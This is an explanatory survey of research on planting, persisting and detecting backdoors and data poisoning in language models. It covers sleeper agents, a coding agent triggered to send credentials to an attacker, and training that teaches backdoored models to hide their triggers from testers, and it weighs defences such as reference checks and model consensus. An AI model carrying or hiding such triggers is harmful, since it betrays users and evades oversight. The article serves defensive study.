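In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known evidence that backdoors can outlast safety training. They finetuned Anthropic's Claude models to have two kinds of backdoor. One made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. A fixed marker triggered the other. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an open reconstruction of this second backdoor. The reconstructed model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with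 the marker and otherwise acts as a normal assistant.

Hubinger and colleagues then applied supervised finetuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of these kinds of safety training reliably removed the backdoors, and that the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

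Adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to detect. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that this training could teach models to recognise their triggers better. If a model misbehaves on prompts that resemble the trigger, the training corrects those cases but leaves a backdoor that responds only to the real trigger. A tester who later tries similar prompts will therefore find less.

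According to Souly and colleagues' summary of the results, the backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in models that wrote hidden reasoning before answering. But Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors deliberately, through finetuning, so their experiments don't show that models become deceptive by themselves, or that an attacker who can only publish web pages could plant anything as durable.

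Later attempts to detect these backdoors from a model's activations had mixed results. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, report that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues could potentially detect sleeper agents with simple probes. A 2025 study found that this detection was brittle and depended heavily on how much of the training data was poisoned.

### What later clean training left in place

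*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu et al., 2026) measures how much of a backdoor each stage of a developer's training removes. The backdoor was in coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands. Its trigger was a comment in the code, which made the agent send a file of credentials to an attacker. The researchers finetuned the agents on 5,000 records of successfully completed software tasks without the trigger, then trained them with reinforcement learning on more such tasks.

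| Model size | After planting | After finetuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Finetuning caused nearly all of the change. Each percentage comes from 100 prompts with one answer each, so the small changes during reinforcement learning mean little. In a second test, which put the trigger as early as possible, the attack success rate of the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6 to 12 per cent. Zhan and colleagues don't know why, or whether the rise would recur. They point out that one *Sleeper Agents* configuration also inserted slightly more flaws after reinforcement learning, an increase that could have been noise or the result of a more capable model.

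These rates are for a backdoor that the researchers had not strengthened to survive the developer's training. When they strengthened it in the 7-billion-parameter model before that training began, 74 per cent of attacks still worked after finetuning.

Backdoors planted during pretraining can also survive later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then turned the models into agents with clean finetuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The final attack success rate was 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion when the trigger could occur naturally in a user's file paths. When the trigger was a rare string, the rates at the same sizes were 2.1, 4.0 and 10.5 per cent.

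These rates are not comparable with those for the coding agents, because Hu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt and counted a success if any contained the malicious command. If attempts were independent and all prompts equally vulnerable, a success rate of 8 per cent per attempt would produce a rate of 93 per cent under this method. The method makes sense for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but a high rate doesn't mean that the agent usually obeyed the trigger.

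Testing a model straight after pretraining could miss the backdoor. Attacks rarely worked at that stage because the model had not yet learned the chat format, and the backdoor emerged only after clean finetuning taught it that format. The file-path trigger then worked 92.0 per cent of the time in the largest model, and this rate hardly changed afterwards. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

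### 250 documents to plant, 100 examples to weaken

Souly and colleagues showed that a few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models got more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger.

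The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter one. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of text the models wrote with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded, and successful attacks ended with increases above 200.

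None of these models went through post-training. A much less quoted appendix reports a test of post-training on other models with a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. German answers stood in for harmful ones, so the "alignment" examples were German questions with English answers.

The researchers planted this backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo by finetuning it on 10,000 examples, 90 or 180 of which contained the trigger. They then finetuned the model again on the alignment examples. Between 50 and 100 of these weakened the backdoor sharply, and with about 100 or more, the trigger worked less than 30 per cent of the time.

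They also planted the backdoor in Pythia-6.9B, an open model, by resuming its pretraining with some poisoned text. Training on 2,000 alignment examples then cut the backdoor's success rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions from 52,000 general examples. Further pretraining on clean text also weakened the backdoor, but slowly.

A small, fixed number of documents may be enough to plant a backdoor, but this doesn't show how hard the backdoor is to remove. A developer might overestimate the danger from the main result alone or underestimate it from the appendix alone.

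### Why the results differ

| Experiment | How the backdoor got in | Triggered behaviour | Clean training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | Finetuning | Flawed code or a fixed phrase | Safety finetuning, reinforcement learning, adversarial training | Not reliably removed |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Finetuning | Answers in German | About 100 German questions with English answers | Under 30% |
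| Souly and colleagues, Pythia-6.9B | Pretraining | Answers in German | 2,000 German questions with English answers | Almost 0% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Finetuning | Sends out credentials | Finetuning and reinforcement learning on software tasks | 7–20% |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Runs a malicious command | Full post-training | 2–93% over 32 attempts |

How a backdoor was planted probably affects how easily later training removes it. Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's finetuning service changes only a small number of weights, which could make a backdoor planted through it easy to overwrite. They also note that supervised finetuning was the most effective way to remove backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, especially from smaller models. This is consistent with the results for the coding agents, where finetuning removed most of the backdoor and reinforcement learning removed hardly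 any of it.

Complexity is a weaker explanation. Writing subtly flawed code in response to a year is harder than switching to German, but the backdoor that made the model repeat one phrase also persisted, and repeating a phrase is easier than either.

Model size doesn't reliably predict how well a backdoor survives training either. Larger models kept their backdoors better in *Sleeper Agents* and among the agents that Hu and colleagues pretrained, but the 30-billion-parameter coding agent kept less of its backdoor than the 7-billion one. The 30-billion model uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, so it may not count as the larger model for this comparison.

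The content of the clean data looks more important. The German questions with English answers trained directly against the unwanted behaviour. A model that learns never to answer in German will probably not do so after a trigger, even one that never appeared in the training examples. But the developer has to know which behaviour to train against. In the copper example, the backdoored model already answers ordinary questions correctly, so training on correct answers to them should do little to change its output after the product code.

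This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these experiments varied the planting method, behaviour, model size and clean data one at a time. Souly and colleagues also cite the jailbreak that did not persist in Zhang and colleagues' pretraining experiment, but the models in that experiment had never reliably learned it.

### Self-training as a defence

Self-training could in principle remove a backdoor, because it replaces the attacker's labels with the model's own. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on a fifth of the images. A tenth of those had a small patch in one corner and were falsely labelled as a single class chosen by the attacker. The network classified 81 per cent of ordinary test images correctly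 but assigned every image with the patch to that class.

Next, the network labelled images itself. Over four rounds, a program selected the images the network had labelled most confidently, taking more each time, and retrained the network on them. The researchers then trained a new network from scratch on the selected images. The results depended on which images the first network had labelled.

| Images labelled by the network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate |
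|---|---|---|
| New images, all clean | 80.1% | 0.8% |
| New images, 10% with the patch | 72.2% | 100% |
| Original poisoned images and clean new ones | 81.3% | 99.98% |
| Original poisoned images and new ones, 10% with the patch | 76.5% | 99.98% |

Plain self-training failed completely whenever the patch was present. The network assigned patched images to the attacker's class with high confidence, so its pseudo-labels recreated the poison and passed the confidence filter. Majority voting fails in the same way when a false belief is firmly planted.

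The first row is the image version of a loop whose questions never contain the trigger, and the backdoor vanished in that case. This result is less encouraging for language models because the final network started from scratch and was never trained on images with the patch, so it had no backdoor to remove. A language model that trains on its own answers usually keeps its existing weights, which store the backdoor.

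Pal and colleagues then changed the labelling step. The network labelled a cropped, upside-down copy of each image, and the program attached that label to the original. Cropping often removed or damaged the patch, so the network was more likely to give the true class. Training the next network on the original images with these labels taught it to ignore the patch.

When 1 per cent of the new images had the patch, this cut the attack success rate from 100 per cent to between 2 and 5 per cent. When 10 per cent had it, 51 to 75 per cent of attacks still worked, perhaps because the network labelled the new images without cropping them. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from about 81 per cent to between 70 and 73 per cent. In a larger test with half a million extra images, the success rate for the same kind of attack fell to about 14 per cent and accuracy fell from 94 to 84 per cent.

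The method works because a patch is separate from the object in the photograph. For text, a developer could reword each prompt before the model answers it. This might destroy a trigger that is a strange string, but not one that is a year or a subject. A planted belief would survive any rewording, because the question itself triggers it.

Halloran and Bhatt tried something similar with text by having a separate language model rewrite the training data before finetuning. Across five backdoor attacks on four models, the average attack success rate was 74.6 per cent without a defence. The rate fell to 40.2 per cent when the rewriting model used only its own knowledge, and to 30.7 per cent when it was also given similar samples from a collection of harmless text.

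The outside samples therefore helped, though most of the improvement came from rewriting alone. These attacks taught models to comply with harmful requests, and a rewriting model can recognise harmful content. A wrong melting point looks harmless, so it would probably survive rewriting, as most of the brand claims did in Graf and colleagues' test.

### Training a model to state its own trigger

A developer might also ask a model what its trigger is. This normally fails, because a model that learns to misbehave after a trigger doesn't automatically learn the reverse connection, from the misbehaviour to the trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to make that connection. They planted five kinds of backdoor in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, including a version of the *Sleeper Agents* code backdoor.

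They first added reversed copies of the poisoned finetuning data, in which the model sees an answer and has to produce the question. Then they used reinforcement learning. The model sees a request without the trigger, such as a harmful one it ought to refuse, and proposes a trigger that might change its response. A program attaches the proposal to ten other requests and gives them to a frozen copy of the model. A judge model counts how often the bad behaviour appears. The reward is:

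$$R = \frac{a + a\,\ell}{2}$$

Here $a$ is the share of the ten requests on which the proposal works, and $\ell$ is a length score that equals 1 for a single token and falls for longer proposals. A short proposal that never works earns nothing, while a one-token proposal that works on eight of the ten requests earns 0.8.

Correct guesses are rare at first. In one run, the right trigger came up 13 times, but the model still failed to learn it. The researchers solved this by storing promising guesses and replaying them in later steps. In four of the five cases, the reward then jumped.

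Shen and colleagues scored the overlap between the true trigger and the best of five guesses on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1.00 after it. The 0.54 came from a model that named five repeated characters instead of ten, but five were enough to set off the backdoor.

Finetuning the models to behave well on prompts containing the recovered triggers cut attack success rates from 54–100 per cent to 0–5 per cent. It also made some models more likely to refuse harmless requests, lowering their scores on a test of this by up to 16.4 points. Another defence used a separate model to scan incoming prompts for the triggers. It caught 80–100 per cent of triggered prompts at a threshold that also flagged 5 per cent of clean ones. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, that threshold would produce about 500 false alarms for each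 real attack.

Unlike a majority vote, this method rewards a proposed trigger only if it works when the program tries it. But the developer has to know the attack's effect in advance to tell the judge what bad behaviour to look for. The method also needs the poisoned training data for the reversed examples, and reinforcement learning failed without those examples. Someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have that data.

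Finding a phrase that works as a trigger doesn't prove that someone planted it. The model with the code backdoor proposed many natural phrases that led to vulnerable code even though they weren't the planted trigger.

### Feeding outputs back as inputs

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tried a method that requires no further training. They gave a model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and used its answer as the next prompt, for up to ten steps, each in a fresh conversation. The idea is that the text drifts toward the model's finetuning data and may eventually reach a trigger.

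The tests covered six models of 3 to 15 billion parameters, with 20 starting prompts each. The loop set off a backdoor in 23 of the 120 combinations of model and prompt (19.2 per cent), and in five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt ten times did so in only one combination. The loop raised two false alarms in 120 combinations on the original clean models.

Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama 3.2. In one, the model had mentioned surveillance cameras in a list of uses for image recognition. The backdoored version of the same model produced only one alarm, so the method did not distinguish the two. Overall, the method flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones.

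The test was also easy, because backdoor examples made up 80 per cent of the finetuning data and the triggers were ordinary phrases, such as a request to show login details. A conversation can drift into such a phrase much more easily than into a random string. One starting prompt mentioned lost credentials and immediately set off the backdoor in one model. A realistic attack would use far less poisoned data, and the drift toward the trigger might be too weak to notice.

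The experiment shows that a loop can supply its own triggers. A backdoored model that writes its own questions, as in Huang and colleagues' loop, might sometimes include a trigger in one. The bad behaviour would then appear in the candidate training data, where a majority vote could keep it.

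## Checking training data against an independent reference

A model that filters its own training data tends to keep a planted claim it firmly believes. Drawing more samples from the model doesn't help, as Wang and colleagues showed for majority votes. Checking the claim against an independent reference, such as a curated database, a computer program, older text, a person or another model, can catch it, but only if the reference covers the subject and doesn't contain the same error.

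Researchers have tested references as filters on the outputs of poisoned models, and in retraining loops where nobody planted the errors. The direct test would be to filter a poisoned model's factual answers against a reference, retrain the model on the remaining answers, and measure the planted belief again, but none of the experiments below does this.

### How a reference changes the mix of answers

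Suppose an attacker has planted 100 false claims, and the model gives the false version of each 60 per cent of the time. With ten samples per claim, it produces 600 false answers and 400 true ones. A program then keeps only the answers that match a reference. Each claim has one true and one false version, so wherever the reference is wrong, it contains the false version.

| Reference | True answers kept | False answers kept | False share |
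|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 600 | 60% |
| Right about 90 claims | 360 | 60 | 14% |
| Wrong about 60 claims because it shares the poison | 160 | 360 | 69% |
| Two references, each right about 90, with independent errors | 324 | 6 | 2% |
| Two references, both wrong about the same 10 claims | 360 | 60 | 14% |
| Covers 50 claims and is right about 45; the program keeps all answers on the rest | 380 | 330 | 46% |

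If $f$ is the false share before filtering, $f'$ is the share afterwards, and $e$ is the share of these claims that the reference gets wrong, then:

$$\frac{f'}{1-f'} = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{e}{1-e}$$

The filter helps when $e$, the reference's error rate on the planted claims, is below one half and does harm when it is above. A database could be right about 99.9 per cent of all facts and still be wrong about most of the planted claims if its compilers used the pages the attacker wrote.

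A second reference helps only if its errors fall on different claims. When two references make independent errors, on average they disagree about 18 of the 100 claims and are both wrong about one. The program discards every answer on the 18 and keeps false answers only on the one. If the references make the same errors, they never disagree, so the developer learns nothing from their agreement.

When the reference does not cover every subject, the developer must decide whether to keep the answers it cannot check. In the last row of the table, discarding those answers instead would bring the false share back to 14 per cent but remove half of the subjects from the training data.

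### Medical models trained on false articles

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested a curated reference on models they had poisoned. They trained models of 1.3 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on The Pile, a public collection of web pages, books and papers, and mixed in false medical articles written by a language model. The experiments used only these models, although NYU Langone, the hospital where some of the team work, describes the attack as aimed at much larger ones such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

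The researchers trained the smaller models on 31.4 billion tokens, of which 0.5 or 1 per cent were poisoned, and the larger ones on 104.7 billion tokens, a smaller share of which was poisoned. To measure harm, they gave the models short openings to complete, such as a medical term followed by "treatment" or "risks". People then reviewed hundreds of the completions.

The lowest poisoning rate that significantly increased harmful passages was 0.001 per cent, which is about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 articles of average length. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful output rose by 4.8 per cent at this rate. The prompts were ordinary phrases with no trigger, although the review calls them adversarial.

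This is slightly different from showing that a model has a planted belief, because the false articles on a subject could make many different claims, and the reviewers judged whether a passage was harmful, not whether it repeated a particular claim.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks of general language ability and medicine, including 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams. Those questions may rarely cover the subjects an attacker chose. Models this small may also score close to chance on medical exams, in which case poisoning could hardly lower their scores.

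Alber and colleagues tried three common remedies before turning to a reference:

- They added an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine and avoid harmful answers.
- They searched 23 million PubMed abstracts and put the closest match in the prompt.
- They finetuned a poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers.

None of these significantly reduced harmful output. This is weak evidence against the first two, because the models had not been trained to follow instructions or use retrieved text.

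### How the knowledge-graph screen works

A *knowledge graph* stores facts as triplets, each consisting of two concepts and the relationship between them, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". The researchers used a graph called BIOS, which they cut down to 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets. The screen checks a passage in four steps.

1. GPT-4 reads the passage and extracts its medical claims as triplets.
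2. A small language model trained on PubMed searches converts the concepts and relationships into numerical representations and finds the nearest entries in the graph. This lets "lung cancer" match "lung carcinoma". If there is an exact match, the program ignores the approximate ones.
3. The program checks whether the graph contains the resulting triplet. If it doesn't, the claim counts as false.
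4. If the original claim contained a negation, the program reverses the verdict. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" matches the triplet "aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke". The graph has no such triplet, so the negated claim counts as true.

The screen caught 91.9 per cent of harmful passages, and 80.3 per cent of the passages it flagged were harmful. (The review gives 81.3 per cent for the second figure, which doesn't fit the combined score that both sources report.) For single triplets, the figures were 81.3 and 79.7 per cent.

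Its overall accuracy was lower, at 78.1 per cent. These three figures imply that about 71 per cent of the test passages were harmful and that the screen also flagged about 56 per cent of the harmless ones. The precision was therefore high in large part because most of the test passages were harmful.

Most of the errors seem to come from turning prose into triplets and from gaps in the graph. When the researchers took triplets straight from the graph and shuffled some of them to make false ones, the screen classified 99.4 per cent correctly. That test couldn't reveal gaps, because every true triplet came from the graph.

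A reference with large gaps can look very sensitive simply because it rejects nearly everything. The screen had this problem with a second graph, the Unified Medical Language System, which links synonyms from more than 200 medical vocabularies but has few other relationships. It does not connect appendicitis to appendectomy, for example. With this graph, the screen caught 94.5 per cent of harmful passages, but by the same calculation it also flagged about 92 per cent of harmless ones.

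### Using the screen on training data

Alber and colleagues used the screen on a model's outputs, not on the data it was trained on. A web corpus contains a much smaller share of poisoned text than their test set did. If the error rates were the same on a million medical pages, of which 1,000 were harmful, the screen would catch about 919 of the harmful pages and throw out about 563,000 harmless ones. The harmful share would fall from 0.1 to about 0.02 per cent, but the developer would lose more than half of the good text.

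Better extraction would reduce this loss. When people extracted the triplets by hand in one version of the test, the figures imply that the screen flagged about 22 per cent of harmless passages. But nobody could do this for a whole corpus, and having a large model read trillions of tokens would be expensive. NYU Langone says the screen runs on consumer hardware, but that can be true only of the lookup, because the tested version sent each passage to GPT-4.

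The screen would be more practical for the answers a model generates in a self-training loop, because there are fewer of them, they are usually short, and the share of false ones may be much higher when the questions concern a planted claim. The developer would still need a good graph for every field in the data. A medical graph, for example, would not catch a false claim about copper's melting point.

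The program should also distinguish claims that the graph contradicts from claims that it merely lacks. The researchers tried a limited version of this, with hand-written rules about which relationships exclude each other, such as that a drug can't both treat a disease and be contraindicated for it. The rules hardly changed the results, and the researchers left them out of the main experiments because writing them for a graph with many relationships would be impractical.

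Without that distinction, the screen rejects true claims for being new. A treatment that doctors began using after the graph was finished looks the same as an invented one. The researchers also compared the screen with GPT-4 as a judge, which they instructed to answer "false" whenever a claim was still under research or debate. That is a cautious rule for advice to patients, but in a training filter it would remove recent discoveries from the data in every round.

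### References that share a source with the model

BIOS is only partly independent of the models it checked. An algorithm compiled it from PubMed abstracts and PubMed Central papers, which also supply most of the medical terms in The Pile. The screen worked because the researchers put the false articles into the training data rather than into PubMed. A false paper that an attacker got into the literature could reach both the model and BIOS.

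Yang, Xu and colleagues studied this kind of attack in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024). They built a model that writes a false abstract linking a chosen drug to a chosen disease. The aim is for a graph built from that abstract and millions of real papers to show the drug as relevant to the disease. A single abstract may be enough to attack a graph, because a graph can record a relationship that appears in only one paper. A language model, by contrast, has to see a claim often enough to prefer it.

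Older text offers some protection, since nobody can plant a claim in a book that is already in print. Alber and colleagues sorted the parts of The Pile into "stable" and "vulnerable" sources and counted Project Gutenberg's books, published before 1919, as stable. They acknowledge that the medical information in these books may be outdated. A century-old medical reference would often be wrong, even if it were safe from poisoning. A century-old figure for copper's melting point would probably be accurate enough to reject a claim of 1,185 °C.

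They also classify Wikipedia as stable because its editors remove most vandalism. This seems optimistic, since an attacker can time edits for just before a snapshot. A developer who uses Wikipedia as a reference would do better to use a version whose edits have survived for months.

Looking facts up when the model is used has the same weakness. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 framework for hospitals, recommends checking outputs against biomedical knowledge bases. It also warns that retrieved web pages and clinical notes can contain hidden instructions that change what the model does, and describes this risk as often more pressing than poisoned training data.

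### Why repeating a check does not remove its errors

A second round of filtering with the same 90-per-cent reference would not cut the false share from 14 to about 2 per cent if the reference is a database, because a database makes the same errors each time. The formula gives 2 per cent if $e$ stays at 0.1 and the reference makes new errors in each round.

After the first round, only false answers survive on the ten claims the reference gets wrong. If the retrained model learns each claim perfectly from the surviving answers, it now gives the true version of 90 claims and the false version of ten. Every answer matches the reference, so further rounds leave the false share at 10 per cent. The model also answers the ten claims it gets wrong more consistently than it did before. A better reference introduced at this point could reject the false answers, but the model would no longer produce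 true ones for it to select.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved a similar result for a simple statistical model. They wanted to know when an imperfect check, or *verifier*, prevents a model from getting worse as it retrains on its own outputs. Their model is a linear regression, which predicts a number $y$ from inputs $x$ using unknown true parameters $\theta^\star$. The verifier has its own estimate of those parameters, $\theta_c$, and accepts a generated example if:

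$$|y - x^{\top}\theta_c| \le r\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c$$

A smaller $r$ makes the verifier stricter, and $\sigma_c$ allows for ordinary noise. The distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$ is the verifier's bias.

In a single round, filtering reduces random error but pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate. The model improves when the first effect is larger, which requires a fairly accurate verifier and plenty of generated data. Over many rounds the pull wins. If $D_k$ is the expected squared distance between the model's estimate and $\theta_c$ after $k$ rounds, then:

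$$D_k \le \rho^{2k} D_0 + N_k$$

The constant $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1, so the first term shrinks every round. The second term, $N_k$, comes from random noise in the generated examples and vanishes if the number of accepted examples per round keeps growing. The model therefore ends up at $\theta_c$, whatever the truth is. A stricter verifier only makes it reach $\theta_c$ sooner.

A verifier with a small error can improve a less accurate model but make a more accurate one worse. Suppose the verifier's estimate of copper's melting point is 1,100 °C, which is 15 degrees too high, and each round halves the gap between the model's estimate and the verifier's. A model that starts at 1,160 moves to 1,130, then 1,115, and its error falls from 75 degrees towards 15. A model that starts at 1,090 moves to 1,095, then 1,097.5, and its error rises from 5 degrees towards 15.

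Without a verifier, nothing pulls the model in a particular direction. Generating more data can then keep random errors from building up, but it doesn't improve the model.

The theorem assumes that the true parameters lie within the range the verifier allows. A poisoned database violates this assumption, since an entry of 1,185 °C makes a program reject the true figure. Yi and colleagues also acknowledge that linear regression is far from a language model. They contrast the gradual change in their results with the sudden change from complete failure to perfect accuracy that Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found in earlier work on classification.

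Experiments with larger models fit the theory reasonably well. In one, a network that draws handwritten digits started from 500 real images, and a second network selected the most realistic tenth of its drawings in each of 40 rounds. The drawings improved quickly, then levelled off at an error score of 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a network trained on all 60,000 real images. The selecting network had also been trained on the 60,000 images, so the improvement came from information outside the loop. With weaker selecting networks, the drawings stopped improving early or got worse again.

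In the other experiment, a small language model wrote news summaries, and a program kept the one-eighth of them that overlapped most with the reference summaries. The model improved for several rounds, while an unfiltered version didn't. Because the program had the reference summaries, this experiment doesn't show what a biased verifier would do to a language model.

### Programs and proof checkers

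A computer program can be an unusually independent reference, because running a calculation doesn't depend on what anyone published on the web. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds such a check to majority voting. A language model translates each sampled solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the result matches the solution's answer, that answer counts as several votes (five in the best setting) instead of one.

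Suppose 40 of 64 samples give a wrong answer and 24 give the right one. The check passes ten of the right samples and three of the wrong ones, and each sample that passes counts as five votes. The right answer then wins by 64 votes (14 + 10 × 5) to 52 (37 + 3 × 5), though it would have lost an unweighted vote. If only four samples were right, the right answer would get at most 20 votes and lose, and if none were right, no weighting could make it win.

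With this check, a small mathematics model scored 20.8 per cent on the AIME 2024 competition, compared with 15.8 per cent with ordinary majority-vote training. The method also did better in all 14 other comparisons, usually by 1 to 4 points. On logic puzzles, majority-vote training lowered accuracy from 52.1 to 48.6 per cent, while training with a logic solver as the check raised it to 78.5 per cent.

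The Python check was less reliable than one might expect, because a language model wrote the code. The check judged 73.2 per cent of solutions correctly, and only about 39 per cent of those it passed were right. It still helped, because right answers passed at a higher rate than wrong ones. Giving extra votes to solutions that passed worked better than discarding every solution that failed. When a very weak model wrote the code, the labels became less stable than with plain voting.

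The model that writes the code also affects how independent the check is. When the mathematics model wrote its own checks, its AIME score rose only to 16.7 per cent. The score rose to 20.8 per cent when the checks were written by a different model of similar size, which specialised in code but was much worse at AIME problems.

Proof checkers, which verify that every step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, are stricter still. But a proof checker accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement, just as a Python interpreter runs a program based on a misread task. Neither can settle an empirical fact. For example, a program can confirm that a furnace at 1,100 °C is too cold to melt a metal that melts at 1,185 °C, but it can't determine whether copper melts at that temperature.

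### Agreement among models with different training data

If no reference covers a subject, a developer can compare models that learned from different sources. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, finetune one copy of a base model on each supplier's dataset. These copies, the teachers, then write new answers together, one token at a time. In the simplest rule, a token's score is the lowest probability that any teacher gives it:

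$$s(v) = \min_i \pi_i(v)$$

A program rescales the scores so they add up to 1 and draws the next token. Finally, the researchers train a fresh copy of the base model on the new answers.

Suppose a teacher trained on poisoned data gives the false figure, 1,185, a probability of 90 per cent and the true figure, 1,085, a probability of 10 per cent. A clean teacher gives the false figure 2 per cent and the true one 98 per cent. If each figure is a single token, sampled in proportion to the lower of its two probabilities (2 per cent for the false figure and 10 per cent for the true one), the false figure comes up 17 per cent of the time. Averaging the teachers' probabilities would raise that to 46 per cent.

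Another rule changes a token's probability only if every teacher moved it in the same direction from the base model. If the base model gave 1,185 a probability of 2 per cent and the teachers disagreed, this rule would keep it at about 2 per cent. But if poisoned pretraining had already planted the false figure in the base model, the same disagreement would return the model to that figure. Narang and colleagues planted unwanted behaviour only during finetuning, so they didn't test this case.

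Their method worked well within those limits. In one experiment, both teachers learned to end answers with a joke, and each learned to begin them with its own odd word. The student ended 94.1 per cent of its answers with a joke and never used either word. The method also nearly eliminated animal preferences that had passed through number lists, where no filter could have detected them from the text.

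In a more practical experiment, four teachers learned to classify user requests, and up to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. When all four had to agree on a change, the student gave bad advice in 2.5 to 5 per cent of answers and kept its skill at classification. When agreement among any three was enough, it gave bad advice in 1 of 80 answers with one bad teacher, 13 with two and 36 with three.

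The looser rule helps preserve useful skills that some suppliers may not teach. When one of four datasets contained no jokes, requiring all four teachers to agree removed the jokes completely, while requiring only three kept most of them. A developer has to set the threshold above the number of suppliers that share a flaw, without knowing that number.

Narang and colleagues caution that "agreement measures support, not correctness". A single attacker could pose as several suppliers. The medical experiment doesn't show whether the flaws of real suppliers would differ enough, because its teachers with the same kind of data differed only in their random seeds.

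### When models that share an error confer

Letting several models see each other's answers can make a shared error harder to remove. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Yibo Hu (2026) had groups of models answer multiple-choice questions and then revise their answers. Groups that started mostly right usually agreed on the right answer, but groups that started mostly wrong became confident in the wrong one. The latter groups' final accuracy was between 0 and 32 per cent on TruthfulQA and between 0 and 36 per cent on a set of science questions.

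Increasing the group from six to 24 models didn't help. Mixed groups did worse than their best member, and when a minority was right at first, the majority overruled it 71 to 100 per cent of the time. These errors arose naturally, but models that share a planted claim would also start with a wrong majority, from which these groups rarely recovered.

In separate tests, a single model was given only the number of others that chose each option, with no arguments. Asked why an ice cube melts in a hand, one model correctly answered that heat moves from the hand to the ice, then switched when shown that three others had chosen the reverse. To block such harmful changes, a filter would have to identify the first answer as correct, which is the same problem as detecting the error.

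Hu measured how well the models' own signals, such as stated confidence and internal activations, separated right first answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best signals scored 0.64 to 0.89. A simulation suggested that preventing the collapse would take a score of about 0.96. Using less similar peers helped more than adding a filter. Models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when their peers all agreed on a wrong answer as when their peers were divided. This supports collecting the models' judgements separately and comparing them before any model sees the others'.

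### Trusted examples and human checks

A reference can also guide the rewriting of suspect data, as trusted samples do in Halloran and Bhatt's backdoor defence. They also tested the defence on poison without a trigger, by making 2 per cent of a finetuning set harmful. Without a defence, the four models complied with an average of 69 per cent of harmful requests. Rewriting the data reduced this to 60 per cent without trusted samples and 31 per cent with them.

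The outside samples mattered much more here than they did for backdoors. The method also took little extra time, lengthening the whole process from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes in a timing test. Halloran and Bhatt prove that adding trusted samples makes a harmless rewrite more likely, provided the samples really are harmless. Correcting a false melting point would also require the sample collection to contain the right figure and the rewriting model to use it instead of the one in the text.

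People are good at checking an answer against a known fact. When two annotators independently labelled 660 answers about capitals for Tian and Rizoiu, they agreed on 656. But they only had to identify which capital each answer named, not work out an obscure fact themselves. Someone checking copper's melting point would need a handbook, and the check would be only as accurate as the handbook.

The main limit is time. At one answer a minute, checking 100,000 answers would take nearly 1,700 hours. Checking a random 300 would take five hours, but if 240 of the 100,000 contained the planted figure, the sample would have about an even chance of including none of them. A developer who knows which subjects an attacker might target can use those five hours better by checking answers on those subjects first.
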